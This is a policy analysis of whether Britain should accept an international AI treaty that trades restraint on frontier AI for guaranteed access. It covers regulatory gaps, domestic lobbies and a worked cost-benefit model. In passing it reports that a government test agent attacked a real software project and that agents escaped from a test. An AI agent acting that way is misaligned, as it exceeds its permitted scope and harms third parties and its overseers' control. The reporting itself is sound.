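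The pressure grew after the summer's accidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) added to the calls for a law. The committee wanted stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to each system's risk. The government's reply, on 20 November, emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

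On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed list of gaps in Britain's AI regulation. Britain has no agreed definition of unacceptable risk, no duty on developers to report incidents or prove a model safe before release, and no power to stop a dangerous model. Whistleblowers at AI companies lack proper protection. The committee recommended action on each gap and suggested a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wanted protections for the public's digital rights and criminal penalties for using models to cause harm.

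Twelve days later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill. Business Quarter reports that he pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which allows ministers to add requirements later, but accepted that it does not fully deal with AI. The bill will make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it would not make a developer report that its own agents had escaped from a test.

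Waiting for a common G20 standard has some advantages. Companies would find it simpler to follow, and they would be less likely to withdraw models from Britain over rules that every large market shared. Acting with other G20 members would also give Britain some protection against American trade threats. But Burnham is asking other governments to support incident reporting and independent checks that British law does not require. The European Union and California already have rules on frontier developers, so negotiators will probably study those as working examples. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain will have spent another year without a frontier AI law.

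### Would the guardrails restrain Britain?

The four guardrails cover how developers build and release models but don't restrict who may train them, so Britain could sign the compact without agreeing to give up building frontier AI. The duties would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies because they develop most of the models.

The rules would still apply to some British work. In July, one of AISI's test agents attacked a real software project. AISI stopped the tests, investigated and published the results, as Narayan told Parliament. The guardrail on openness would require roughly the same response. Other parts of government might find this harder. Ministers have promised only to review whether the cyber bill's reporting rules should cover government services.

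Two of the guardrails could disadvantage Britain more than they seem to. The one on human control responds to the prospect of AI that builds its own successors. If the compact limited how much of this research AI could do, a British laboratory would lose what might be its easiest way to catch up, which is to use AI to make up for the experienced researchers it lacks. The leading companies already use AI heavily in their research and would keep the progress they had made with it.

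The guardrail on public benefit includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. A strict reading of that conflicts with publishing a model's weights, since a developer cannot recall them once anyone has downloaded them. Britain's cheapest fallback model would probably be built on Chinese open weights. A compact that discouraged companies from releasing powerful weights might make the world safer, but it would also make Britain more dependent on American models. British negotiators would need to decide their position on open weights before the technical talks began. China might also refuse a text that seemed aimed at its most successful exports.

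### Are states without frontier models better brokers?

Burnham has called Britain an "honest broker", citing its expertise and its good relations with the European Union, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham did not mention Britain's lack of frontier models, though it could help, because a country with no frontier company of its own is less likely to write rules that favour one.

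Nuclear history gives this idea some support. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and did not want any, began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for a treaty to stop their spread. The General Assembly backed the proposal unanimously in 1961. Ireland helped bring about the treaty that followed but had much less say in its terms, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it to suit themselves.

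Nuclear weapons gave Britain less influence over the 1963 test ban than one might expect. They got it a seat at the talks in Moscow that summer, but the Americans and Russians did most of the bargaining. Harold Macmillan had pressed President Kennedy that spring to try again for a ban, and his persistence probably mattered more than anything his delegation did in Moscow.

Britain is also less neutral than Ireland was. China knows that Britain belongs to Five Eyes and sided with Washington at the Paris summit. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes AI safety as one of the few areas where Britain could usefully work with China, and China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration supports this view. But accepting British views on what Chinese companies may release would be a much larger concession than signing a declaration.

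A broker also has to look independent of AI companies. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She was concerned about ARIA, but a foreign negotiator might also wonder how far Britain's AI policy reflects what American companies want.

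There is good evidence that the countries and companies with frontier models will ignore Britain when it suits them. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules for AI. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined them even though his company has its headquarters in London and Burnham telephones him for advice.

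Other governments have been more willing to accept British ideas than British leadership. The testing institutes, the published safety policies and the scientific report all came out of summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted, and some have lasted through changes of government in London and Washington. A promise to stay out of frontier AI might make Britain look a little more impartial, but it would not give the United States a new reason to sign the compact. The accidents of 2026 and pressure from American voters are more likely to give it one.

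## Who in Britain argues for accepting, refusing or hedging?

People in Britain who debate sovereign AI mostly argue about money and suppliers, and rarely discuss treaties. They disagree over how much Britain should pay to depend less on American models, though few of them think it can match the American laboratories. A separate group of campaigners wants binding limits on the most advanced AI in every country. Each group's reasons suggest how it would respond to an offer of access in exchange for restraint.

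### Refusing to rely on foreign companies

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, takes one of the hardest lines. In October it warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" and asked for a single action plan for sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The government had just added £60 million to its £500 million Sovereign AI programme. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point called piecemeal announcements like this "tactical at best" and wanted a detailed strategy written into the defence budget. She presumably doesn't object to all foreign suppliers, since Check Point is an Israeli company.

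The executives who asked for £20 billion in September described the choice as "resilience or reliance" (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). Their best evidence is the June ban on Anthropic's models. In July, the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies" for technology (University of Oxford, 2026, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*). Labour faced criticism in September that it had "no plan" for a foreign company or government cutting off systems that critical services need (Koopman, 2026, *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'*).

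But it is easier to show that dependence is dangerous than that spending on British companies would end it. A British data centre still needs American chips, and a foreign company can buy a successful British start-up. Some of UKAI's members also stand to gain, because a national plan would probably bring them public contracts.

UKAI has asked for a plan, which is much less than asking for a national frontier laboratory. A treaty limit set well above anything its members could train would have little direct effect on them, and those that build products on American models might welcome guaranteed access. Its members would probably still oppose a promise of restraint, since it would weaken the case for spending public money on British AI.

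### Hedging against a cut-off

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wants Britain to build some things and buy others. It wrote to Narayan in July, before the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI, but the government did not publish the letter until 19 October. The council warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" that could not shape the technology (quoted in Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

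The council defines AI sovereignty as enough influence over how people develop and use AI for Britain to meet its own goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). This is a much looser standard than being able to manage without another state's permission. A country could meet it without training a frontier model, and perhaps even after promising not to, if it had good enough alternatives when it lost access to a model it relied on.

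The council wants the government to map Britain's AI infrastructure and have one official coordinate investment decisions. It also recommends more support for skills, research and access to data. Its most practical idea is to test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, with time on the national supercomputers. Britain would also keep using the leading foreign models. Such a trial could show whether a British model is good enough for a hospital before anyone has to rely on it in an emergency.

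The council weakens its advice by leaving the hardest decision to ministers. It asks them to form a clear view of "where national capability matters" and "where dependence is acceptable". Nearly everyone in the debate could agree to that, including people who disagree about which category frontier models belong in.

George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued in October that Britain needs its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). In its November roadmap, the institute rejects trying to match the leading laboratories and proposes a medium-sized national model, with open weights, from late 2027. Critical services would have two suppliers, and the government would give a special label to strategically important companies.

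Britain has enough computing power to train a medium-sized model. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The whole of Isambard-AI could do that in about seven weeks. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will use more than 2,000 times as much computation as this example by late 2027.

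A model of that size would not replace the best American ones, but nobody could switch it off. Its builders would know what data had gone into it, and they would gain experience that Britain would need if it ever attempted something larger. But by 2027 a ministry may be able to download a better foreign model for free. The institute would then have to persuade the ministry to use a weaker model because of where it came from, which might be easy for intelligence work but difficult for a busy hospital.

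The two-supplier rule would protect a service if one company failed or withdrew a product. It would offer less protection from the US government if both suppliers were American, since Washington could restrict both, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. To guard against that, the service would need a second supplier outside American control or a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines. The label might help ministers decide which companies to support or protect from takeovers, but it would not give those companies any customers.

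Aleksei Turobov (2025), a Cambridge researcher, would find customers more directly, by requiring a rising share of public spending on AI to go to British companies. This would give new companies steady income, though officials might have to buy worse products, and American companies would certainly complain. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) has a similar aim, to keep Britain able to make its own strategic choices, and concludes that government policy could not yet do this.

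Other hedgers doubt that Britain can do enough alone. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, describes one camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best access, and another that would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries need. In *Locked in*, published in November, IPPR is closer to the second camp but thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint, an essential part of the supply chain, by itself. It recommends that Britain combine with other middle powers until together they become indispensable.

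In a related proposal in July, Chatham House suggested that the Sovereign AI fund back open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners to build shared capabilities that no member could afford alone. Pooling would save money, but each country would have to trust the others not to restrict the results in a crisis. The projects would also take years to become indispensable to the Americans, and Britain would remain dependent in the meantime.

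### Accepting foreign models and using them well

The Tony Blair Institute comes closest to recommending non-frontier status in practice. In his foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Blair calls the wish to build everything at home understandable but wrong. He argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow, and impossible for most countries. He worries more that countries that fail to use the best systems will become dependent on countries that do.

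Song and colleagues describe a choice among three aims: control over technology at home, access to the most capable systems, and policies that fit together. They think no state can maximise all three. A country that insists on domestic models, for example, may get more control but less capability. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* sorts technologies by how much control a government needs, and calls this approach "Control, Steer, Depend". A government would directly control systems such as those that hold its most sensitive data, steer others through regulation and purchasing, and depend on foreign suppliers for most frontier capabilities, on negotiated terms.

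The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to have domestic computing for critical services and fallback options in case foreign access fails, rather than leave everything to foreign companies. Under its approach, Britain would have large data centres but mostly run other countries' models in them. The institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* warned in 2025 that Britain was building too slowly to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

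The case for using AI rather than building it is strong for ordinary work. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that manufacturing, healthcare and shipping can get most of the benefits of AI from a model near the frontier. A hospital that reorganises its appointments around last year's model may gain more than one that buys this year's model without changing how it works. On this view, being a "high-value AI customer" is not so bad, provided the customer can change supplier.

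But last year's model may not be good enough to stop an attacker who has this year's. The plan also depends on Britain negotiating lasting access, and the June ban, five months after the institute published its paper, showed how hard that could be. The institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, an American software company that sells cloud services to governments. He could gain if more governments adopted AI. The argument may still be right, but it deserves the same caution as UKAI's.

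Martha Dacombe would rely on another British strength, soft power, which is the ability to influence others without threats or payment. She accepts that worries about AI safety are justified but thinks they are leading Britain towards choices that could leave it more vulnerable. But soft power has limits, since AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 despite its reputation.

### Limiting advanced AI everywhere

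ControlAI, a London campaign group, bases its case on the dangers of AI. It wants binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its call for British rules, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. The campaign supports specialised AI for science and medicine, so its backers don't have to oppose most of what British AI companies do.

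The campaigners argue that an AI system nobody can control would endanger Britain wherever it was built, and that owning a British model would offer no protection. Some people inside the companies agree about the danger. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying he was deeply worried that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger shared the concern and put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 per cent, as Dacombe reports. That number is an informed guess, since there is no record of similar events to base it on, but even a much lower figure would justify considerable caution.

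Britain cannot impose such limits alone. If Parliament banned very large training runs, American and Chinese companies could continue theirs, and Britain would give up some bargaining power for very little extra safety. ControlAI therefore wants an international agreement. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years and setting international limits on the compute that developers may use. A joint international laboratory would do the most advanced work that was still allowed.

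ControlAI's supporters, who fear superintelligence, might accept an agreement that reserves frontier AI for a few states if those states also faced strict limits, because fewer developers would be easier to inspect. Without those limits, they would have good reason to reject it, since they would gain little from Britain staying out while American companies continued to race each other. The Tony Blair Institute might still accept such a deal for the sake of access.

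### What the armed forces need

Defence specialists have stronger reasons than most people to want British control. APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), a record of evidence given to a cross-party group of parliamentarians, concludes that Britain already has innovative technology. It asks whether industry can turn this into equipment fast enough to protect the country's sovereignty and the credibility of its deterrent. The WiredGov article makes an exception to its own argument for some military uses, where a model that reacts milliseconds faster than the enemy's could matter.

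Britain could become as dependent on a British AI supplier as on a foreign one. The techUK article on defence points out that during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the American armed forces faced losing an AI system they used across their operations and had no adequate substitute. Anthropic is an American company, so using a domestic supplier evidently did not prevent the dependence. This is a good argument for having independent testers and holding the model's weights, but a weaker one for building a British rival to OpenAI.

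Defence spending could still change what is possible. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems, and the Ministry of Defence has reserved £400 million to support British innovation, Kendall told RUSI in April (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Most of this will probably pay for drones and specialised software. But Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure*, expects defence spending and the pursuit of sovereign AI to contribute to a race among more countries, with security as a bigger motive. If that happens, each government will find it harder to accept limits that its rivals might evade.

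### The parties and the public

Labour has wanted both to build AI and to restrain it. Under Starmer, Kendall promised that Britain would be "an AI maker not just an AI taker". Burnham now says that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI, and Narayan has not ruled out new laws. In September he wrote to the business committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). That position would let ministers consider a treaty without committing them to anything.

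The Conservatives founded AISI while in office but decided not to legislate. In their 2024 manifesto, the Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework covering AI in every sector and said Britain should join talks on technology between the United States and the European Union. The Greens promised a precautionary approach, aligned with Britain's European neighbours. Reform UK has pledged to repeal the Online Safety Act. This suggests it would sympathise with American complaints about British rules, but it is little evidence of the party's view of frontier models.

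None of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Green manifestos in 2024 proposed that Britain give up frontier AI. They are a weak guide to what the parties would do now, because they came out two years before the access disputes and the summer's accidents. The debate also does not divide neatly by party. ControlAI has supporters from several parties, and Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party, tabled the Lords debate on technology and national sovereignty in July (House of Lords Library, 2026).

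Polls suggest that the public is more cautious than ministers. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed over 2,000 adults for the campaign group ControlAI. It found that 87 per cent would support a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent would ban developing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI chose the questions, and people who approve of a ban in a survey may change their minds when they hear its drawbacks.

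The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Turing Institute found similar results in a larger survey that did not ask about superintelligence. Of about 3,500 people, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product. Public caution is also a problem for the Tony Blair Institute's plan, which depends on people using AI widely. The institute's own 2025 polling with Ipsos found that 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

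These surveys measured support for safety rules and attitudes to AI. Respondents were not asked to choose between a British model and reliable access to an American one, or to say whether a promise of restraint would be acceptable if other countries made it too. Citing YouGov's 60 per cent as support for a two-tier treaty would go well beyond the question asked.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

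Some of these disputes would shrink with better evidence, while others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Fact or value? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is another American cut-off, and how long would it last? | Fact, but a forecast | The record of access since June and the terms of any new agreement |
| Is a model some months behind good enough? | Fact, different for each use | Trials in hospitals, ministries and cyber defence |
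| Do countries gain more by using AI or by owning it? | Mostly fact | Data on productivity, wages and profits |
| Could people lose control of advanced AI? | Fact, but very uncertain | Better tests, though none can settle it in advance |
| How much should Britain pay to be independent? | Value | A political choice |
| Is a foreign supplier acceptable if it provides the better service? | Value | A political choice |
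| How much national advantage should Britain give up to make the world safer? | Value | A political choice |

The first question matters most to the dispute between UKAI and the Tony Blair Institute. In an invented example, a cut-off would cost Britain £10 billion and has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, so the average loss is £500 million a year. A fallback model that prevented half the damage would save an average of £250 million a year, so a treasury that looked only at averages would refuse to pay £400 million a year for it. Someone who especially feared a disaster, or disliked depending on Washington, might pay anyway, as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim. If the chance of a cut-off were one in five, the fallback would save £1 billion a year on average, and both sides should want it.

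ControlAI's disagreement with the other groups is harder to resolve. If Hubinger's 10 per cent is roughly right, the economic arguments hardly matter, but someone who thinks the figure is one in a million can reasonably concentrate on growth. People who agree on the probability can also disagree about what Britain owes other countries, and so about whether it should lead by example or wait until the United States and China have signed.

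### Support for a formal promise

The clearest British arguments for a formal promise come from campaigners who want every country to make one. *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty that would bind Britain along with the United States and China. PauseAI, a campaign group with a British branch, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe. It also says that individual countries should pause now, without waiting for a treaty. A British pause of that kind would be a real sacrifice of sovereignty in UKAI's terms, but it would be a national law that Parliament could repeal, and Britain would get nothing in return.

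The people most interested in access generally recommend policies that a government could reverse. The Tony Blair Institute would have Britain depend on foreign frontier models, but none of the seven recommendations in its paper is to promise never to build one. The camp that IPPR describes as accepting dependence would negotiate the best access it could get, and could in principle offer not to build frontier models in return. It would then need to decide what access would justify a promise that the next government could not easily withdraw.

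## What terms would make acceptance worthwhile?

Promising not to build frontier AI would be worthwhile for Britain only if it got something in return that it could not already buy. The most detailed proposal for restraint falls short of this standard because it offers safety and a supply of chips but no right to use another country's models. Britain would gain more from terms that store model weights in Britain, let it train a fallback model, and release it from its promise if the United States cut off access.

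### What the proposals ask and offer

The fullest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every member, including the United States and China, stop training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

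Those limits are low. Isambard-AI could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over five days, and its operators would need the inspectors' approval for any run longer than about 75 minutes. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, including Isambard-AI, would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Work on medicines and self-driving cars could continue, but the draft also restricts research on general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Google's London researchers would have to work on something else, and the chip designer Fractile probably would too.

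In return, members could normally buy AI chips from one another and keep running existing models, while countries that stayed out might face sanctions. But members would need the owner's permission to use a model they had not trained, so British customers would keep their current access only as long as the companies and the US government allowed it. The main benefit to Britain would be that everyone else had also stopped building frontier AI.

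Other plans have similar parts. *The Closing Window* (2026) combines limits on training compute with the consolidation of chips, research restrictions and international checks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Britain's terms would depend on what the United States and China offered other countries.

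*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to the two-tier bargain. It combines a non-proliferation treaty, whose main incentive to join is access to advanced chips, with a frontier project run by the United States and its allies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two other inducements, a joint laboratory and a share of AI resources. It also describes a penalty, under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

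Researchers who study middle powers suggest ways for these countries to get access to frontier AI without promising restraint. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that they should import it through long-term agreements between their governments and the developers. He considers the Tech Prosperity Deal perhaps the closest existing model. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership of democracies that would develop its own models and give members influence over training and guaranteed access to the models.

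| Proposal | What Britain would give up | What Britain would get |
|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some research, private use of large clusters | Restraint by all members and a supply of chips |
| Non-proliferation treaty with an American-led project | A frontier programme of its own | Chips, and perhaps a part in the project |
| Partnership of middle powers | Money and some national control | Shared models and a say in how they develop |
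| Government-backed import deals | No formal right to build | Access under contract |

### Comparing the choices

A simple calculation can compare accepting the bargain with refusing it. Let V be the value to Britain of fully reliable access to frontier models, and F the extra value of owning one. The reliability of access is a with the bargain and n without it. A national programme costs K and succeeds with probability s. The influence Britain gains by accepting is worth I.

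If Britain accepts, it gets aV + I. If it refuses and tries to build, it pays K. Success then gives it V + F, while failure leaves it with the access it had anyway, worth nV. On average, refusing is worth s(V + F) + (1 − s)nV − K. Accepting is at least as good if:

(a − n)V + I + K ≥ s[(1 − n)V + F]

The left side is what Britain gains by signing, including the money it saves. The right side is the chance that a programme would succeed, multiplied by what success would add.

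Suppose V is 100, F is 20, n is 0.8, K is 10 and I is 5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. If a national programme has a one-in-ten chance of success, the right side is 4 and Britain should accept if a is at least 0.69. If the chance is one in two, the right side is 20 and a must be at least 0.85.

The first result, that Britain would accept less reliable access than the 0.8 it already has, depends on assuming that it would otherwise spend 10 on a programme that would probably fail. But Britain can also refuse and build nothing, which is roughly its present policy and is worth 80 on these numbers. The bargain needs a reliability of at least 0.75 to beat that. Building is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above one in four.

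| Chance that a national programme succeeds | Reliability needed to beat building | Reliability needed to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Britain should accept only if the bargain passes both tests, so the higher figure in each row applies. Even 0.75 is too low, because it leaves out the value of the option to build later, which a country keeps if it does nothing. If that option is worth 5, the required reliability rises to 0.8, and Britain would be giving up the option in exchange for influence alone.

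### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation ignores the safety Britain would gain if other countries were restrained too. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a country that stops alone is exposed to foreign progress, whereas two countries that stop together both gain. Britain should count this gain only to the extent that its signature makes restraint elsewhere more likely. Suppose worldwide restraint is worth 1,000 to Britain, and its signature makes such an agreement one percentage point more likely. Signing is then worth another 10, and the reliability needed for it to beat doing nothing falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Britain would get the safety without signing if the agreement would go ahead anyway, and there would be little safety to gain if the frontier states planned to keep racing.

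Refusing might also worsen Britain's access. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to put pressure on weaker ones. If Washington threatened to cut Britain's access from 0.8 to 0.6 unless Britain signed, refusing would be worth only 60, and Britain should accept the deal even if its reliability were as low as 0.55. The deal would look much better even though Washington had offered nothing more.

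Dennis and colleagues also point out that a scheme to share benefits may be redundant if the market would spread them anyway. This is a bigger problem for Britain than for poorer countries, because British companies already buy the models. The calculation also leaves out the timing of any loss of access, although a government might reasonably pay extra to avoid a cut-off during a cyberattack.

### How much a fallback model adds

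If access is 80 per cent reliable and Britain has a fallback model that provides 60 per cent of the value, Britain gets 92 per cent of the value of fully reliable access. The access itself provides 80 percentage points, and the fallback recovers 12 of the 20 that would otherwise be lost.

One test gives some support for the 60 per cent figure. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, about 60 per cent of the 28.5 completed by the leading American models. But it finished the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report these results in *Sovereign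 by necessity* and call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". For the hardest defensive work, a fallback might be worth far less than 60 per cent.

Britain's incentive to sign therefore depends heavily on whether the agreement permits models below the frontier. Suppose Britain could fall back on such models if it refused to sign, so that doing nothing is worth 92. If the agreement bans them, its reliability must be at least 0.87 for signing to be worthwhile. If it allows them, 0.68 is enough. Both figures ignore the cost of the fallback, which would probably be modest. Woodward and Rogoyski put the domestic infrastructure for running such models at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

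The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would rule out most new fallback models. A medium-sized national model of 100 billion parameters, like the example worked out for the Alan Turing Institute's plan, would exceed its main limit ninefold. Britain could still run existing open-weight models and train each of them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about half a day's work for Isambard-AI. It would want to download the best ones before the treaty took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping copies in any case, because the US government has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and access to a download site, like access through a subscription, can end suddenly.

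Under that treaty, a stored fallback would stay close to the frontier because nobody could train anything much better. In a two-tier agreement, the frontier states would keep improving their models, so a fixed limit would leave Britain further behind every year. Britain should therefore ask for a limit that rises with the frontier. If it could use a tenth as much compute as the largest permitted run, and the size of that run grew fivefold a year, it would stay about 17 months behind in compute.

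### Access for companies, weights and notice

Guaranteed access for British companies would be the most valuable term, and one of the hardest to write. Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer: the seller may raise prices, restrict supply or cut the customer off. Companies can deal with higher prices if they can change supplier. Restricted supply is harder to prevent, because running AI takes a lot of computing power and a developer may prefer to use its chips for American customers or its own training. Without reserved computing capacity, a guarantee could leave a hospital with legal access to a model that was too slow to use.

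A guarantee against a cut-off has to come from the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Compensation is the simplest remedy. A payment of 60 per cent of the loss would be worth as much in the calculation as the fallback model, although it would not help a bank in the middle of an attack. The developers would also have to sign because, as the think tank ORF Middle East points out, foreign institutions cannot compel a private American company to provide a model.

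Four days after the June ban, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). B.T.'s Danish report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes that the G7 has no formal powers. Its members could announce such a scheme but would need a separate agreement to make it binding.

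Holding the weights in Britain would protect access better than a promise to keep serving customers, but the classified design discussed earlier would cover only defence and intelligence work. To protect companies' access as well, developers could store encrypted weights in British data centres, and a third country that both sides trusted could release the key if normal access stopped for 30 days. Developers would worry about theft, so Britain would probably have to concede more for this term than for any other.

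Britain would also need enough chips to run the weights. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips, and Isambard-AI has enough for about 85 such groups. That might keep essential public services going, but businesses would need private data centres. If recent trends continue, after a year without updates Britain's copy would manage tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest models could.

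Notice before a cut-off would make a fallback model more useful. Suppose a cut-off lasts a year and a hospital needs three months to switch. With three months' notice, it gets 60 per cent of the value for the whole year. Without notice, it gets nothing for the first quarter, so the average falls to 45 per cent and the total in the earlier example falls from 92 to 89. In a cut-off as short as the June ban, a fallback that took three months to start would be no use.

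Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice from a state that wanted to leave the treaty. This would not help Britain if the United States stayed in but restricted Britain's access, so the notice clause should cover suspensions of access as well as withdrawal from the treaty. The United States would surely insist on an exception for emergencies. Britain could accept one if it had a time limit and left older models running.

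### A verifier's role, a vote and shared revenue

The other benefits would matter less to Britain than access. In the calculation, all the influence Britain gains is worth 5. Without that influence, the reliability needed for accepting to beat doing nothing would rise only from 0.75 to 0.8.

A role in verification would use AISI's skills, but the draft treaty gives the main role to the United States and China. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, but both superpowers would have to agree to it. The inspected country and the requesting country would then approve the team, so British experts might often be acceptable to only one of them. Inspections would help Britain find out whether others were secretly training large models, which matters for safety, but they would not keep American models available in Britain.

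A vote could be worth more, because the rules might change after Britain signed. Under the draft, the United States and China make up the first executive council and can amend the treaty for every member if they both agree. The head of its technical body can also change the compute limits immediately for 30 days if there is a security risk. Britain might sign a treaty that allowed its fallback model, only for the council to ban the model later.

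Council decisions need unanimity, so a British seat would come with a veto. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members but want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises a related worry that joint projects could end in gridlock or that the US government could be outvoted. A narrower right might be easier to win. Britain and the other non-frontier states could have a collective veto over lower limits for their own models, but no say in how the frontier states ran theirs.

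Shared revenue is a poor fit for Britain. Dennis and colleagues suggest cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund, mostly to help countries with a national income per person of $14,005 or less. Britain's is more than three times that. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, also focuses mainly on poorer countries. Britain would more likely be asked to contribute to a worldwide scheme than receive money from it.

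It would also take a lot of money to make up for unreliable access. If V is £38 billion a year, the MPs' highest estimate of AI's benefit to British output, each percentage point of reliability is worth £380 million a year. A payment of £800 million a year, about what the digital services tax raises, would make up for only a two-point fall in reliability. But unlike the other terms, money is something Britain can hold in advance. The developers could put a deposit in a British account, and the Treasury would keep it if access ended.

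### Who would enforce the bargain against Washington?

The draft treaty gives Britain almost no way to enforce it. A member with a complaint can take it to the executive council, which can demand extra monitoring or call for sanctions. But the council cannot act without the consent of the United States, which can also veto action by the UN Security Council. An international court could rule in Britain's favour, but it could not make an American company turn a model back on.

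*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a stronger method from earlier research, in which members would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any member could stop AI development by withholding its key. Britain could use such a key to respond if the United States secretly trained a forbidden model. The key would be much less useful in a dispute over access, because stopping American data centres would not restore service to British hospitals and might interrupt whatever service they still had. The United States is also unlikely to give such a key to a country it can cut off so easily.

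The exporter's self-interest would give Britain some protection. Leicht argues that cutting off a customer country would wreck the exporter's international credibility and its AI companies' business for years. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that American companies need their foreign revenue, but add that the June ban shows a government can override the companies' commercial interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States could make its promises of restraint credible, but leaves open how this would work among several countries.

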